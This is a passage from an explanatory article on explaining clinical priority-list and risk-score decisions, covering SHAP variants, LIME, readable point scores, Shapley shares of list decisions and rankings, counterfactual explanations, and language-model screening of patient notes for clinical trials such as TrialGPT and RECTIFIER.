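Borrowing values from other patients causes problems when items are correlated. Kidney function, for example, usually declines with age. If SHAP keeps a patient's age of 88 and borrows kidney function from a random reference patient, it may run the model on an 88-year-old with the kidney function of a 20-year-old. The training data probably included no such patient, so the model's prediction may be meaningless, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

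The alternative is to borrow kidney function only from patients of a similar age. Researchers call this conditional SHAP, and they call the version that ignores the correlation interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients but creates a different problem. For example, another invented score gives 4 points for poor kidney function and does not use age. Half of the patients are over 75. Poor kidney function affects 50% of these older patients and 10% of the younger ones, so the average score is 1.2. A patient over 75 with poor kidney function scores 4, which is 2.8 above average.

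Interventional SHAP gives all 2.8 points to kidney function and none to age, because changing the age never changes the score. Conditional SHAP gives age some credit even though the score doesn't use it, because knowing that the patient is over 75 raises the expected score from 1.2 to 2. Age gets 0.8 points when it is added before kidney function and none when it is added after, for an average of 0.4. Kidney function gets the remaining 2.4.

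Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more pessimistic and calls the choice a "catch-22". For a clinician deciding whether to override a listing, the interventional version seems better because the clinician wants to find the entry that produced the result. The conditional version can show a contribution from age even when the score ignored it, which would lead the clinician to check the date of birth needlessly. A researcher who wants to know which patients tend to be at risk might reasonably prefer the conditional version.

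*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites work showing that a developer could use the interventional version's unrealistic inputs to hide a biased model, which is a risk for anyone buying a commercial product. The model discriminates when scoring real patients but gives harmless results on the artificial mixtures, so the SHAP chart looks harmless too.

### Why an attribution is not a cause

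The admission added 4 points to the first patient's score, but keeping the patient out of hospital would not necessarily have made them safer. The admission may only be a sign of how ill they already were. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an attribution, which divides up a prediction, from a causal effect, which is what would happen if someone changed the item in the real world. Treating an attribution as a causal effect requires assumptions that researchers rarely state and that seldom hold.

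Mistaking an item that raises the score for a cause of the danger could be harmful when the item is a treatment. A prescription in REACH VET's data may raise a veteran's score because doctors give the drug to people who are already in danger. Stopping the drug would lower the score and might leave the veteran worse off.

Some items with large contributions have no connection with the illness. Suppose one laboratory's machine gives higher readings on a blood test than another's, and which machine is used has nothing to do with how sick the patient is. A good model would correct for the machine, and SHAP would then give the machine a contribution. The chart would accurately reflect the model, but a clinician would find no medical reason for that contribution. Statisticians call such items suppressor variables, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values and SHAP among the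 many methods that give weight to them.

### Guessing what the model would do

An attribution often does not show how the score would respond to a different value, though a clinician might expect it to. For example, a score might give 0 points for normal blood pressure, 1 for slightly low and 4 for very low, with a population average of 1. A patient whose pressure is slightly low then gets a contribution of 1 − 1 = 0. On the chart, blood pressure appears hardly to matter for this patient, even though a small further fall would add 3 points.

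Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. In their setup, a user sees only the attributions for one case and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves nearby, such as whether its prediction rises or falls as a certain item increases. For a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, a user of SHAP may do no better than guessing at random. SHAP attributions also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be very different from its behaviour near the patient. Many pairs of models therefore share the same attributions but respond differently when an item changes.

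The theorem concerns the worst case. It requires a method of inference to work for every model in the class, so a particular SHAP chart may still be a good guide. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across simple polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Linear models are an exception, so someone who knows the baseline can safely draw conclusions from the attributions for REACH VET's z.

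They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with changed values. GPs could do this for QCovid with the online calculator, for example to see whether a patient's score would change much if the BMI were normal. A SHAP chart may not answer that question directly.

### Different methods, different reasons

SHAP and its alternatives often explain the same result differently. The best-known alternative is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It makes many randomly altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies most like the patient. The explanation consists of the weights in that sum.

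*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes two drawbacks of LIME. Its contributions do not have to add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so a reader cannot use the total to check whether anything is missing. A new set of randomly altered copies of the patient's data can also produce a different explanation for the same patient, especially if the patient is unusual or close to the model's dividing line. On a priority list, patients close to that line are those whose listing is most open to dispute.

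Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and a third method, Integrated Gradients, on four real datasets and found that the methods frequently contradicted one another, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because LIME describes how the model behaves near the patient, while SHAP describes how the patient's score differs from a baseline. But a reviewer who sees only one chart cannot tell whether another method would have put a different reason at the top. A developer may also be tempted to choose the method whose charts look most sensible to doctors, even if another method describes the model more faithfully.

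The way developers prepare the data can also change how much each item appears to contribute. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* describes earlier experiments in which grouping ages into bands changed the SHAP results, sometimes even though the trained model stayed the same.

Retraining a model can change its explanations without changing its accuracy. *Signal or noise?* describes neural networks that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks were trained on the same data, with only the random starting point changed. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The networks had apparently reached similar answers in different ways, so an attribution might correctly describe how one network reached its answer and still be a poor guide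 to what matters in the patient's heart.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable, and a computer has checked the proof. It concerns rankings of items by their overall importance to a model. If kidney function and age carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on kidney function, and another an equally accurate model that relies more on age. A ranking that stays the same across both runs must then be wrong about one of the models, unless it declares the two items tied instead of ordering them. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, rankings changed with retraining in 68%.

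A hospital that updates its model every year could therefore find that the most important item has switched from kidney function to age, even though its patients have not changed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP results of at least 25 models and reporting ties. The average would help a committee that wants to know which data matter in general, but it is less useful for explaining why a particular patient was listed, because only one of the models scored that patient.

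A hospital also cannot assume that an accurate model has reliable explanations. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (removing items to see what changes) on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity and distribution of the data, and more accurate models did not always have better explanations. The hospital would therefore have to test the explanations on its own patients' data.

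### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations making high-stakes decisions should avoid these difficulties by using models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation of a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated to follow) can never be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell in which cases.

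This is a strong objection to methods like LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one. It applies less well to SHAP, whose exact values add up to the patient's actual prediction. SHAP's weakness is that it omits information, such as the bonus for having both an admission and heart failure, which a reviewer would see at once in the point score.

Rudin also argues on practical grounds that clinicians often know something the database does not contain, and that a readable model lets them see what is missing and allow for it. CORONET, for example, did not account for the invented patient Christine's recent chemotherapy, and a short, visible rule would have made that gap easier to notice.

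Scores that use fewer items are also less likely to contain an error. If each item has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a five-item score contains at least one error for about 5% of patients, and a 61-item score does for 46%. Many of these errors would make little difference to the result, but the reviewer would have far more entries to check with the longer score.

Rudin calls it a "myth" that simple models must predict less well than complex ones, at least for structured data with meaningful items, such as diagnoses and test results. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a theoretical reason. Chance strongly influences many outcomes, which limits how well any model can predict them. As a result, many different models do about equally well, and among so many, some are likely to be simple. Simple models, in Rudin's sense, include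 short point scores, small decision trees and additive models, which give each item its own curve and add up the results.

The argument does not extend to tasks such as image recognition, where chance has little influence on the right answer and complex neural networks do much better than simple models. Rudin puts language in the same group. Most priority lists seem to be good candidates for simple models, because they use coded records to predict outcomes such as hospital admission or death, where chance matters a great deal. A system that reads free-text clinical notes is a much weaker candidate.

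*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten kinds of model at identifying which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. It measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. The ten models ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440, and the readable one, an explainable boosting machine (a kind of additive model), reached 0.8430. Removing two items that mostly reflect an existing diagnosis of heart disease had lowered every model's accuracy by about 0.05, roughly ten times the gap between the best model and the worst.

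The survey result supports Rudin on accuracy, though it concerns past heart attacks, not future need. The model was also only partly readable. It had 37 items, each with its own curve, plus terms for pairs of items, so a busy clinician could not take it in at a glance.

Other recent work does find that making a model transparent can reduce its accuracy. *RegScore* (2025) describes scoring systems for pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and reports that estimates became less accurate in moving from the best black box towards the readable score. That black box combined several kinds of data, so complexity could improve it more than it could improve a model that uses only coded records. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, also note that transparent models have sometimes performed less well than black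 boxes in complex tasks.

Turning a model into a point score can also reduce accuracy because developers have to simplify the weights, as *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) explains. Suppose the exact weights for admission, heart failure and missing BMI were 4.4, 2.6 and 1.6, which round to 4, 3 and 2. A patient with only an admission should rank above one with heart failure and a missing BMI, by 4.4 to 4.2, but after rounding the second patient leads by 5 to 4. If the cut-off fell between them, rounding would change which patient got the call. Rudin argues that developers should search for the best whole-number score from the start rather than round the weights of an existing model.

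Rudin accepts that this search takes computing power and expertise, and that many organisations lack people who can do it. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) warns that point scores with many bands and unequal weights can also demand more mental effort from clinicians than a short checklist. Evidence on this is thin, and the extra effort would be small where a computer adds up the points and the clinician only reads the result.

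Hatherley and colleagues' more basic reply to Rudin is that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on those reasons anyway. An approximate explanation can likewise help clinicians predict how a system will behave, and some experiments have found that explanations improve their decisions. This is a fair defence of explanations when no readable model performs well enough. It is less convincing when a reviewer needs to know whether a wrong entry put a patient on a list, because a plausible explanation that misses the entry leaves the mistake in place.

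Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require developers to report how accurate a readable model would be. The milder rule looks easier to defend for priority lists, since a health service would know how much accuracy it would give up by choosing a readable model. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* likewise argues for deciding case by case whether to accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for an explanation.

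A patient's place in a ranked list depends on other patients' scores as well as their own, so even a fully readable score does not fully explain the ranking. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) shows that the item with the smallest weight in a score can have the most influence on who ranks highest.

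## Why a patient fell above or below the cut-off

In the invented point score, the patient has 9 points: 4 for a recent admission, 3 for heart failure and 2 for a default BMI. This breakdown explains the score, but not why 9 points were enough for a place on the list.

### Sharing out a yes or no

The Shapley calculation works for a decision as well as for a score. Being on the list counts as 1 and being off it as 0, and in each order the item that brings the running score up to the cut-off gets all the credit:

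| Order | Running score | Reaches 8 with | Reaches 6 with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, heart failure, BMI | 4, 7, 9 | BMI | Heart failure |
| Admission, BMI, heart failure | 4, 6, 9 | Heart failure | BMI |
| Heart failure, admission, BMI | 3, 7, 9 | BMI | Admission |
| Heart failure, BMI, admission | 3, 5, 9 | Admission | Admission |
| BMI, admission, heart failure | 2, 6, 9 | Heart failure | Admission |
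| BMI, heart failure, admission | 2, 5, 9 | Admission | Admission |

With a cut-off of 8, each item gets the credit in two of the six orders, so each has a share of one third. The patient needs all three items to get onto the list. If someone measures the patient's BMI and it is normal, the score falls to 7 and the patient comes off the list. A chart of the score would show BMI as the smallest contribution, so a busy reviewer might not check it.

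With a cut-off of 6, the admission gets the credit in four of the six orders and the other two items in one each, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Removing the admission leaves 5 points and takes the patient off the list. Removing heart failure leaves 6 and removing the BMI default leaves 7, so neither changes the result by itself. The BMI default still has a share of 1/6 because removing it would take the patient off the list if the heart failure entry were also wrong.

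Equal shares of the decision can mislead. If the cut-off were 2, any one item would be enough and the first one counted would get the credit, so each would have a share of one third, as with a cut-off of 8. But with a cut-off of 8, one wrong entry is enough to take the patient off the list, whereas with a cut-off of 2 all three would have to be wrong.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. In one of their examples, three items have Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10, which add up to a score of 22, and the cut-off is 1. The item with the value of 10 has no effect on the decision, because it adds to the score only when one of the others is present, and either of those is enough to reach the cut-off.

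### When other patients set the cut-off

Now suppose the nurse has time to call only two patients, and the other candidates score 8, 8 and 5. The patient comes first with 9 points. Removing any one of the three items would leave the patient with at most 7 points, behind both candidates on 8, and so without a call. The patient needs all three items to get the call, so each item's share is one third.

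Then someone corrects another candidate's record, which lowers that candidate's score from 8 to 4. The patient now needs only 6 points to beat the candidate who scored 5, so the shares become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The BMI default no longer decides the outcome, even though nobody has changed the patient's record.

The items also contributed to the patient's rank. Against the original candidates, a patient with none of the three items would come fourth, so together the items are worth three places. Averaging over the same six orders gives:

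| What the shares explain | Admission | Heart failure | Missing BMI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Places gained, against 8, 8 and 5 | 4/3 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3 |
| One of two places, against 8, 8 and 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| One of two places, against 8, 5 and 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

All four rows are correct. A service that shows a reviewer only the top row has explained the score and left out the competition.

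The simplest remedy is to show how far the patient's score was from the cut-off. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021), which concerns recommender systems, uses the rule that an item leaves a list of the top K when its score falls below that of item K+1. For a patient on a priority list, the cut-off is therefore the score of the first patient left off. The service has to save that score when it makes the list, because it may be different a week later.

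### What ShaRP and RankSHAP calculate

ShaRP, the software that Pliatsika and colleagues wrote for explaining rankings, does this kind of calculation for larger datasets. To work out how much an item contributed to one person's rank, it goes through these steps:

1. Replace some of the person's values with those of someone else in the ranking.
2. Put the altered record back among everyone else's unaltered records and note its rank.
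3. Replace the item in question as well, and note how far the rank moves.
4. Repeat this with other combinations of items and other people, and average the movements using Shapley's weights.

To explain why a patient is or isn't in the top 100, for example, the software checks whether the altered record is in the top 100 instead of recording its rank. The baseline is the other people in the ranking, not a patient with no points.

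A higher score does not always bring a higher rank. Pliatsika and colleagues give the example of a college applicant, Dia, whose total rises from 4.4 to 4.6 when her essay mark goes up by a point, but who stays in third place. An attribution of her score would credit the essay with the increase, although it did not improve her rank.

Their main case study is a ranking of 189 US computer science departments by publications in four areas. Texas A&M came 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, but systems research contributed most to its rank. The four areas moved it up by 20.8, 19.5, 18.7 and 2.0 places from the middle of the table, which puts it almost exactly at 34th. The results for score and rank differ partly because many departments have nearly equal scores, so a small gain can move a department past many others in one part of the table and past none in another.

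ShaRP was also better than SHAP at distinguishing departments with similar publication figures but very different ranks, to which SHAP gave nearly identical explanations. In a user study of 13 academics and research staff, the seven who saw explanations of rank answered 73% of questions correctly, while the six who saw explanations of score answered 67%. With so few participants and a difference of only one or two questions out of 22, this is weak evidence that explanations of rank are easier to use.

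Explaining ranks could take too long for a health service. An exact explanation of one person's rank took about 33 minutes with ten items of data on about 3,500 people. Using a small sample of the other people cut this to about nine seconds with little loss of accuracy. REACH VET has far more items and patients, so it would need much rougher approximations.

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2025) has a similar name but a different purpose, which is to find the words that do most to put a whole page of search results in a good order. The method removes words from the query and the documents, ranks all the documents again, and measures how much worse the order has become. It then uses Shapley's formula to divide the loss among the words. Applied to patients, it might show that recent admissions do most to bring the neediest people to the top. That might be useful to the manager of a list,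 but it would not explain to a doctor why a particular patient is on it. The method would also require some measure of each patient's need. If the service took that measure from the score itself, the list would look perfectly ordered however bad the score was.

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to rebuild the original order from the attributions alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, RankSHAP scored 0.56 to 0.63 for lists of ten documents but only 0.36 to 0.47 for lists of a hundred. It beat the competing methods at both lengths. Thirty people who used its charts to put five passages in order scored 0.56, compared with 0.52 for the next best method and 0.23 for charts of random numbers.

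Neither method was built for patient lists. The ShaRP experiments used data on universities, tennis players, incomes and job applicants, and the RankSHAP experiments used web pages and news articles. There is also some reason to test such methods specifically near the cut-off. Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues compared several methods' explanations with the known contributions in a readable ranking model in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*. No version of LIME was faithful in all cases, and faithfulness depended partly on how high the explained document ranked.

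### Why one patient and not another

A clinician with two patients on the same ward may ask why one got a call and the other did not. ShaRP can answer this by using the second patient as the baseline for the first. With a point score, subtraction is enough. Suppose the service also gives 4 points for repeated falls, and one of the candidates on 8 has had an admission and repeated falls:

| Item | Patient | Other candidate | Difference |
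|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Missing BMI | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Repeated falls | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | +1 |

The admission adds the most points to the patient's score, but it doesn't contribute to the patient's lead over the other candidate. That lead is one point, and two of the patient's points come from an assumed BMI. If the real BMI is normal, the other candidate should come first, and a reviewer could act on this in a minute.

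Pliatsika and colleagues found a similar pattern among the computer science departments. Georgia Tech ranked one place above Stanford because its lead in systems outweighed Stanford's higher figures in the other three areas. *Why This, Not That?* (2026), also on recommender systems, looks for the smallest set of items in a user's profile whose removal would reverse the order of two recommendations. For the two patients here, removing the BMI default alone would reverse their order.

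Sometimes there is no good reason why one patient came ahead of another. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, measure how much an item's data can change before its rank moves significantly. In their invented league table, the top university would drop to third with four fewer publications in one field, but to fourth only with 17 fewer, so the top three are in effect tied. If a cut-off splits a group like this, the score is a poor reason for choosing between the patients on either side, and the clinician's own knowledge of them should count for more.

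### Searching for a small change

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the data would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the idea for automated decisions in general. Their example is a person who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The lender does not have to reveal how its model works, and the software only needs to run the model repeatedly. For a patient on a list, the search goes roughly like this:

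1. Choose the result to look for, in this case "off the list".
2. Change one or more items, run the model again and, if places are limited, compare the new score with everyone else's.
3. Of the changes that produce the chosen result, keep the smallest.
4. Drop any part of the change that turns out to be unnecessary.

The last step matters because a change can include items that make no difference. Fernández-Loría and colleagues require an explanation to be a set of items whose removal changes the decision, where removing only some of them would not. With a cut-off of 6, the patient has two such explanations. One is the admission, and the other is heart failure and the BMI default together. Removing the admission and the BMI default would also take the patient off the list, but removing the admission alone is enough. A reviewer learns more from these two explanations than from the shares of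 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Deciding which change is smallest gets harder when items are measurements. As *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out, different items are rarely comparable, and nobody can say how many years of age equal one point of BMI. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that item typically varies in the population:

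distance = Σ |new value − recorded value| / typical variation

This formula tends to favour changing only a few items, but it does not guarantee a short answer. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) compares four methods on the same kind of data. Wachter's method changed an average of 61.6 items, which is too many for a clinician to check. The other three averaged 55.7, 11.9 and 2.4, and a clinician could check the two or three changes made by the last of these.

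A search can also produce impossible values. In an early run on data about law students, Wachter and colleagues got a race of −0.4, where the only codes were 0 and 1, and a grade average of −1.6. Restricting each item to its permitted values prevents this, but the search can still return a combination of values that no patient would have. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), on heart recordings, therefore separates whether a change alters the model's result from whether it makes clinical sense, and warns that a change can do either without the other.

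Counterfactual explanations can borrow values from real patients to keep them realistic. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. In one case, replacing the patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen supply with another patient's would have brought the risk below the 95th percentile. The 39 nurses and physicians in the study responded more favourably to attributions than to counterfactuals, but nearly half wanted more than one type of explanation together.

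Often several changes are equally small. With a cut-off of 8, removing any one of the patient's three items would take the patient off the list. A service that shows only one of these explanations has to choose between true statements, and "without heart failure, this patient would not be listed" sounds a lot better than "without an assumed BMI, this patient would not be listed". *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that methods define a minimal change differently, so a single case can have many valid explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) adds that even very similar methods can give significantly different explanations, and favours running several methods and offering a choice. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* describes DiCE, a widely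 used program that looks for explanations that differ from each other and lets the user limit how far each value may move. For a short point score, the service can list every explanation.

### Correcting the record or changing the patient

Wachter and colleagues also tried their method on a model of diabetes risk. The explanation for one woman was that her score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test were 154.3. A doctor could read this as a reason to check the laboratory result or as a target for treatment, and the explanation does not indicate which is appropriate.

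If the system listed a patient because it assumed a high BMI, but the patient's real BMI is 22, entering the real value corrects an error in the record. That error is a good reason to override the original listing. If the BMI really was high and the patient then loses weight, the original listing was right, and only future lists should change. Huang and Grote (2026) make the same distinction between contesting a past decision and changing a future one in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

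The search is better suited to correcting data than to predicting the effects of real changes in a patient, because it changes items one by one as if they were independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this as a sensible way to look for errors, since a typing mistake in one entry does not alter the others. Real changes in a patient are seldom independent. Weight loss may also lower blood pressure, for example, and the explanation would miss that. Wachter and colleagues accept that a doctor who wants to know which treatment would move a patient out of danger may need a model of cause and effect.

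Being on a priority list is usually an advantage, so an explanation of what would have put a patient on the list can be mistaken for advice. For example, "You would have received a call if you had been admitted to hospital" may be accurate, but nobody should seek admission because of it.

Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals are much use even for finding errors, and call them inefficient. The invented patient shows why they may be right. A reviewer who sees only the explanation about heart failure would check that diagnosis, find it correct and accept the listing without noticing that the BMI was missing. A list of the values used, with the assumed ones marked, would show this immediately. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. This seems especially suitable for clinicians, who often already suspect that a particular entry is wrong.

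### "Why was this patient left off?"

An exclusion is harder to explain than a listing. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that most systems make a default decision unless the data give enough reason for another one. On a priority list, the default is to leave the patient off. The explanation for an exclusion is therefore often just that there was not enough evidence to include the patient, which is true of nearly everyone.

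A patient with an admission, heart failure and a normal BMI scores 7 when the cut-off is 8. Any further item worth a point would have put this patient on the list, so a search for changes that would reverse the decision could return dozens of illnesses the patient does not have. Other answers would be useless because a doctor cannot act on them. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* gives three small changes that would each have altered a low-risk patient's result, and one of them is being older, which a doctor can use only if the recorded date of birth is wrong.

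*Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (2024) deals with a similar question about experts who miss the top of a ranking, and searches for the fewest new skills that would bring them in. For patients, the search should cover only entries that could plausibly be missing, out of date or wrong. A reviewer could work through the following:

- **Did the system score the patient at all?** If it had no record, or an earlier rule removed the patient, the score is not the reason.
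- **How far short was the patient?** The reviewer needs the patient's score and the cut-off from the same day. If places were limited, the cut-off is the score of the last patient to get one.
- **Would a plausible correction have been enough?** Suppose the GP knows that the patient keeps falling but has never entered it. Adding the 4 points for repeated falls gives 11, well above the cut-off.
- **Did someone remove the patient after scoring?** If so, the reviewer needs that person's reason.

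If no plausible correction to the record would raise the patient's score to the cut-off, checking the record further is unlikely to help. Any case for adding the patient then has to rest on something the score does not count, such as the recent death of the patient's carer.

A change unrelated to the patient might also have reversed the decision. If there are two places and the other candidates score 8, 8 and 5, a patient with 7 points comes third and is not selected. With three places, the patient would have been selected, but an explanation that lists only the patient's own data would leave that out.

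## Written reasons produced by language models

A point score does not count repeated falls that the GP has described in the notes but never coded. A language model can read the notes and write a sentence or two about why the patient qualifies. A clinician will find this explanation easier to read than a chart of Shapley values, but it needs more checking.

### From notes to a judgement

A typical system selects patients in four steps:

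1. Search the patient's notes for the passages most relevant to each criterion.
2. Give those passages to the language model and ask whether the criterion is met, not met or unknown.
3. Have the model write a reason and point to the sentences that support it.
4. Combine the judgements into a yes, a no or a score.

Suppose a service offers home visits from a heart failure nurse to patients who meet three criteria. In June the model produces this for a woman of 78:

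| Criterion | Sentence in the notes | Judgement | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure with symptoms | "Known heart failure, now breathless walking to the shops" | Met | Breathlessness is a symptom of her heart failure |
| Hospital admission in the past six months | "Discharged 12 March after four days on cardiology ward" | Met | The admission ended three months ago |
| Lives alone | None | Unknown | The notes do not mention who she lives with |

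Whether she gets the visits now depends on whether the service counts an unknown criterion as met.

The service could also ask someone for missing facts. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system for cancer trials, tested on invented cases, that labels each patient eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. If a patient is ambiguous, the system emails the investigator for the missing facts. A language model extracts the answer from the reply, and a fixed rule then reclassifies the patient.

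A score can hide the gap. If the service ranks patients by the share of criteria they meet, the woman gets the same two-thirds score as a man who meets the first two criteria and lives with his wife. One phone call might put her ahead of him, but a reviewer who sees only the scores has no reason to call.

### A reason for every criterion

*Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original TrialGPT, which is built on GPT-4. It works in much this way, although it looks for trials to suit a patient rather than patients to suit a trial. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes a reason, gives the numbers of the relevant sentences and then chooses a label, which can be "not enough information".

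Three physicians checked the output for 1,015 pairs of a patient and a criterion. They rated 87.8% of the written reasons correct, 9.7% partly correct and 2.6% incorrect. The model's labels were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 88.7% to 90.0% for the physicians' own labels before they agreed on the answers. The most common fault among the 26 incorrect cases was to answer "not enough information" when a reader could have inferred the answer. For example, if the woman's notes said "widowed, no family nearby, neighbour looks in each morning", most GPs would conclude that she lives alone.

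Jin and colleagues also compared ways of combining the judgements to rank trials. About 57% of the top ten trials were suitable when ranked by the share of inclusion criteria met, and 67% when GPT-4 read all the judgements and gave each trial an overall eligibility score. The GPT-4 ranking is harder to explain because a reviewer can't recompute its scores the way they could recount the criteria met. They could agree with every judgement in the table and still not know why one trial ranked above another.

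In a user study, two doctors screened 36 pairings of a patient and a trial, one doctor with TrialGPT's output and the other without. Screening took about 35 seconds per pairing with the output and 61 without. Accuracy was 97.2% with TrialGPT and 91.7% without, a difference of two pairings, which could easily be chance. Thirty-five seconds leaves little time to check the sentences supporting each label.

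### Screening real records

The patient descriptions in the TrialGPT study averaged 89 to 156 words, depending on the dataset. Real records are much longer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance* (Unlu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes RECTIFIER, which screens patients at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham for a heart failure trial. The patients it screened had an average of 120 notes each from the previous two years.

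RECTIFIER cuts the notes into passages of up to about 750 words. For each of 13 questions, it finds the three passages closest in meaning and passes them to GPT-4, which answers yes or no. The system keeps links to the original notes, but GPT-4 doesn't write a reason and can't answer "unknown". The lack of an "unknown" option is probably acceptable for a question about dialysis, since notes would normally mention it, but would work badly for "lives alone".

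A fixed rule marks a patient ineligible if the answer is yes to any of the 12 exclusion questions or no to the question about symptomatic heart failure, so anyone with the 13 answers can redo this step. Judged against an expert clinician's reading of the charts, RECTIFIER found 92.3% of eligible patients and correctly rejected 93.9% of ineligible ones, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for the hospital's study staff.

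The hospital group then ran a randomised trial that assigned 4,476 patients to screening by RECTIFIER or by staff, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* (2025). In the RECTIFIER group, staff quickly reviewed the charts of patients the system had judged eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* reports that this method identified 458 eligible patients (20.4% of its group), while manual screening identified 284 (12.7%) over the same period. Callers who did not know how each patient had been screened then invited the eligible patients to join the heart failure trial, and 35 from the RECTIFIER group and 19 from the manual group enrolled.

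This is good evidence that RECTIFIER and staff together recruit faster than staff alone. The trial did not measure the effect of explanations, because it did not compare reviewers who had them with reviewers who did not. Staff also reviewed only patients whom RECTIFIER had accepted, so they could not identify any it had wrongly rejected.

Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, reversed TrialGPT's usual direction of matching to list patients for a single dementia trial at a Texas health centre. They used Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on the centre's own computers, and listed patients who scored at least 2 on a scale that runs to about 3. Of 149 patients, 11 were truly eligible. The system listed nine of them and three who were not. A human screener who reviewed the 55 patients with at least a moderate score from the system found four of the 11. The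 two eligible patients the system missed had scored about 1.7, so a reviewer who looked just below the cut-off would have seen them. With only 11 eligible patients, the true share of eligible patients that the system finds could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 95%.

Results also vary with the criteria. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* (2025), ChatGPT-4.0 found all the suitable patients for some breast cancer trials and none for others. Newer models probably misread notes less often, but clinicians still reject many matches. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) reports that oncologists confirmed about 75% of the 23,912 matches proposed by a cancer trial system used for 3,804 patients. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* found that human reviewers with AI support were the most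 accurate, and the support helped most with tumour biomarkers and cancer staging.

All of these systems screen patients for clinical trials, where recruiters usually want every eligible patient. A system that fills a referral list with limited places must also rank the patients who qualify, and judging each criterion correctly does not determine their order.

### Does the quoted passage support the judgement?

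A reviewer can check a written reason by looking up the evidence it cites. Software can do part of this by confirming that the quoted words appear in the notes. TrialGPT avoids misquotation more simply by returning sentence numbers, which the display can use to copy the sentences from the record. The physicians agreed that 90.1% of the sentences it cited were relevant, and it found 87.9% of the sentences they had marked themselves.

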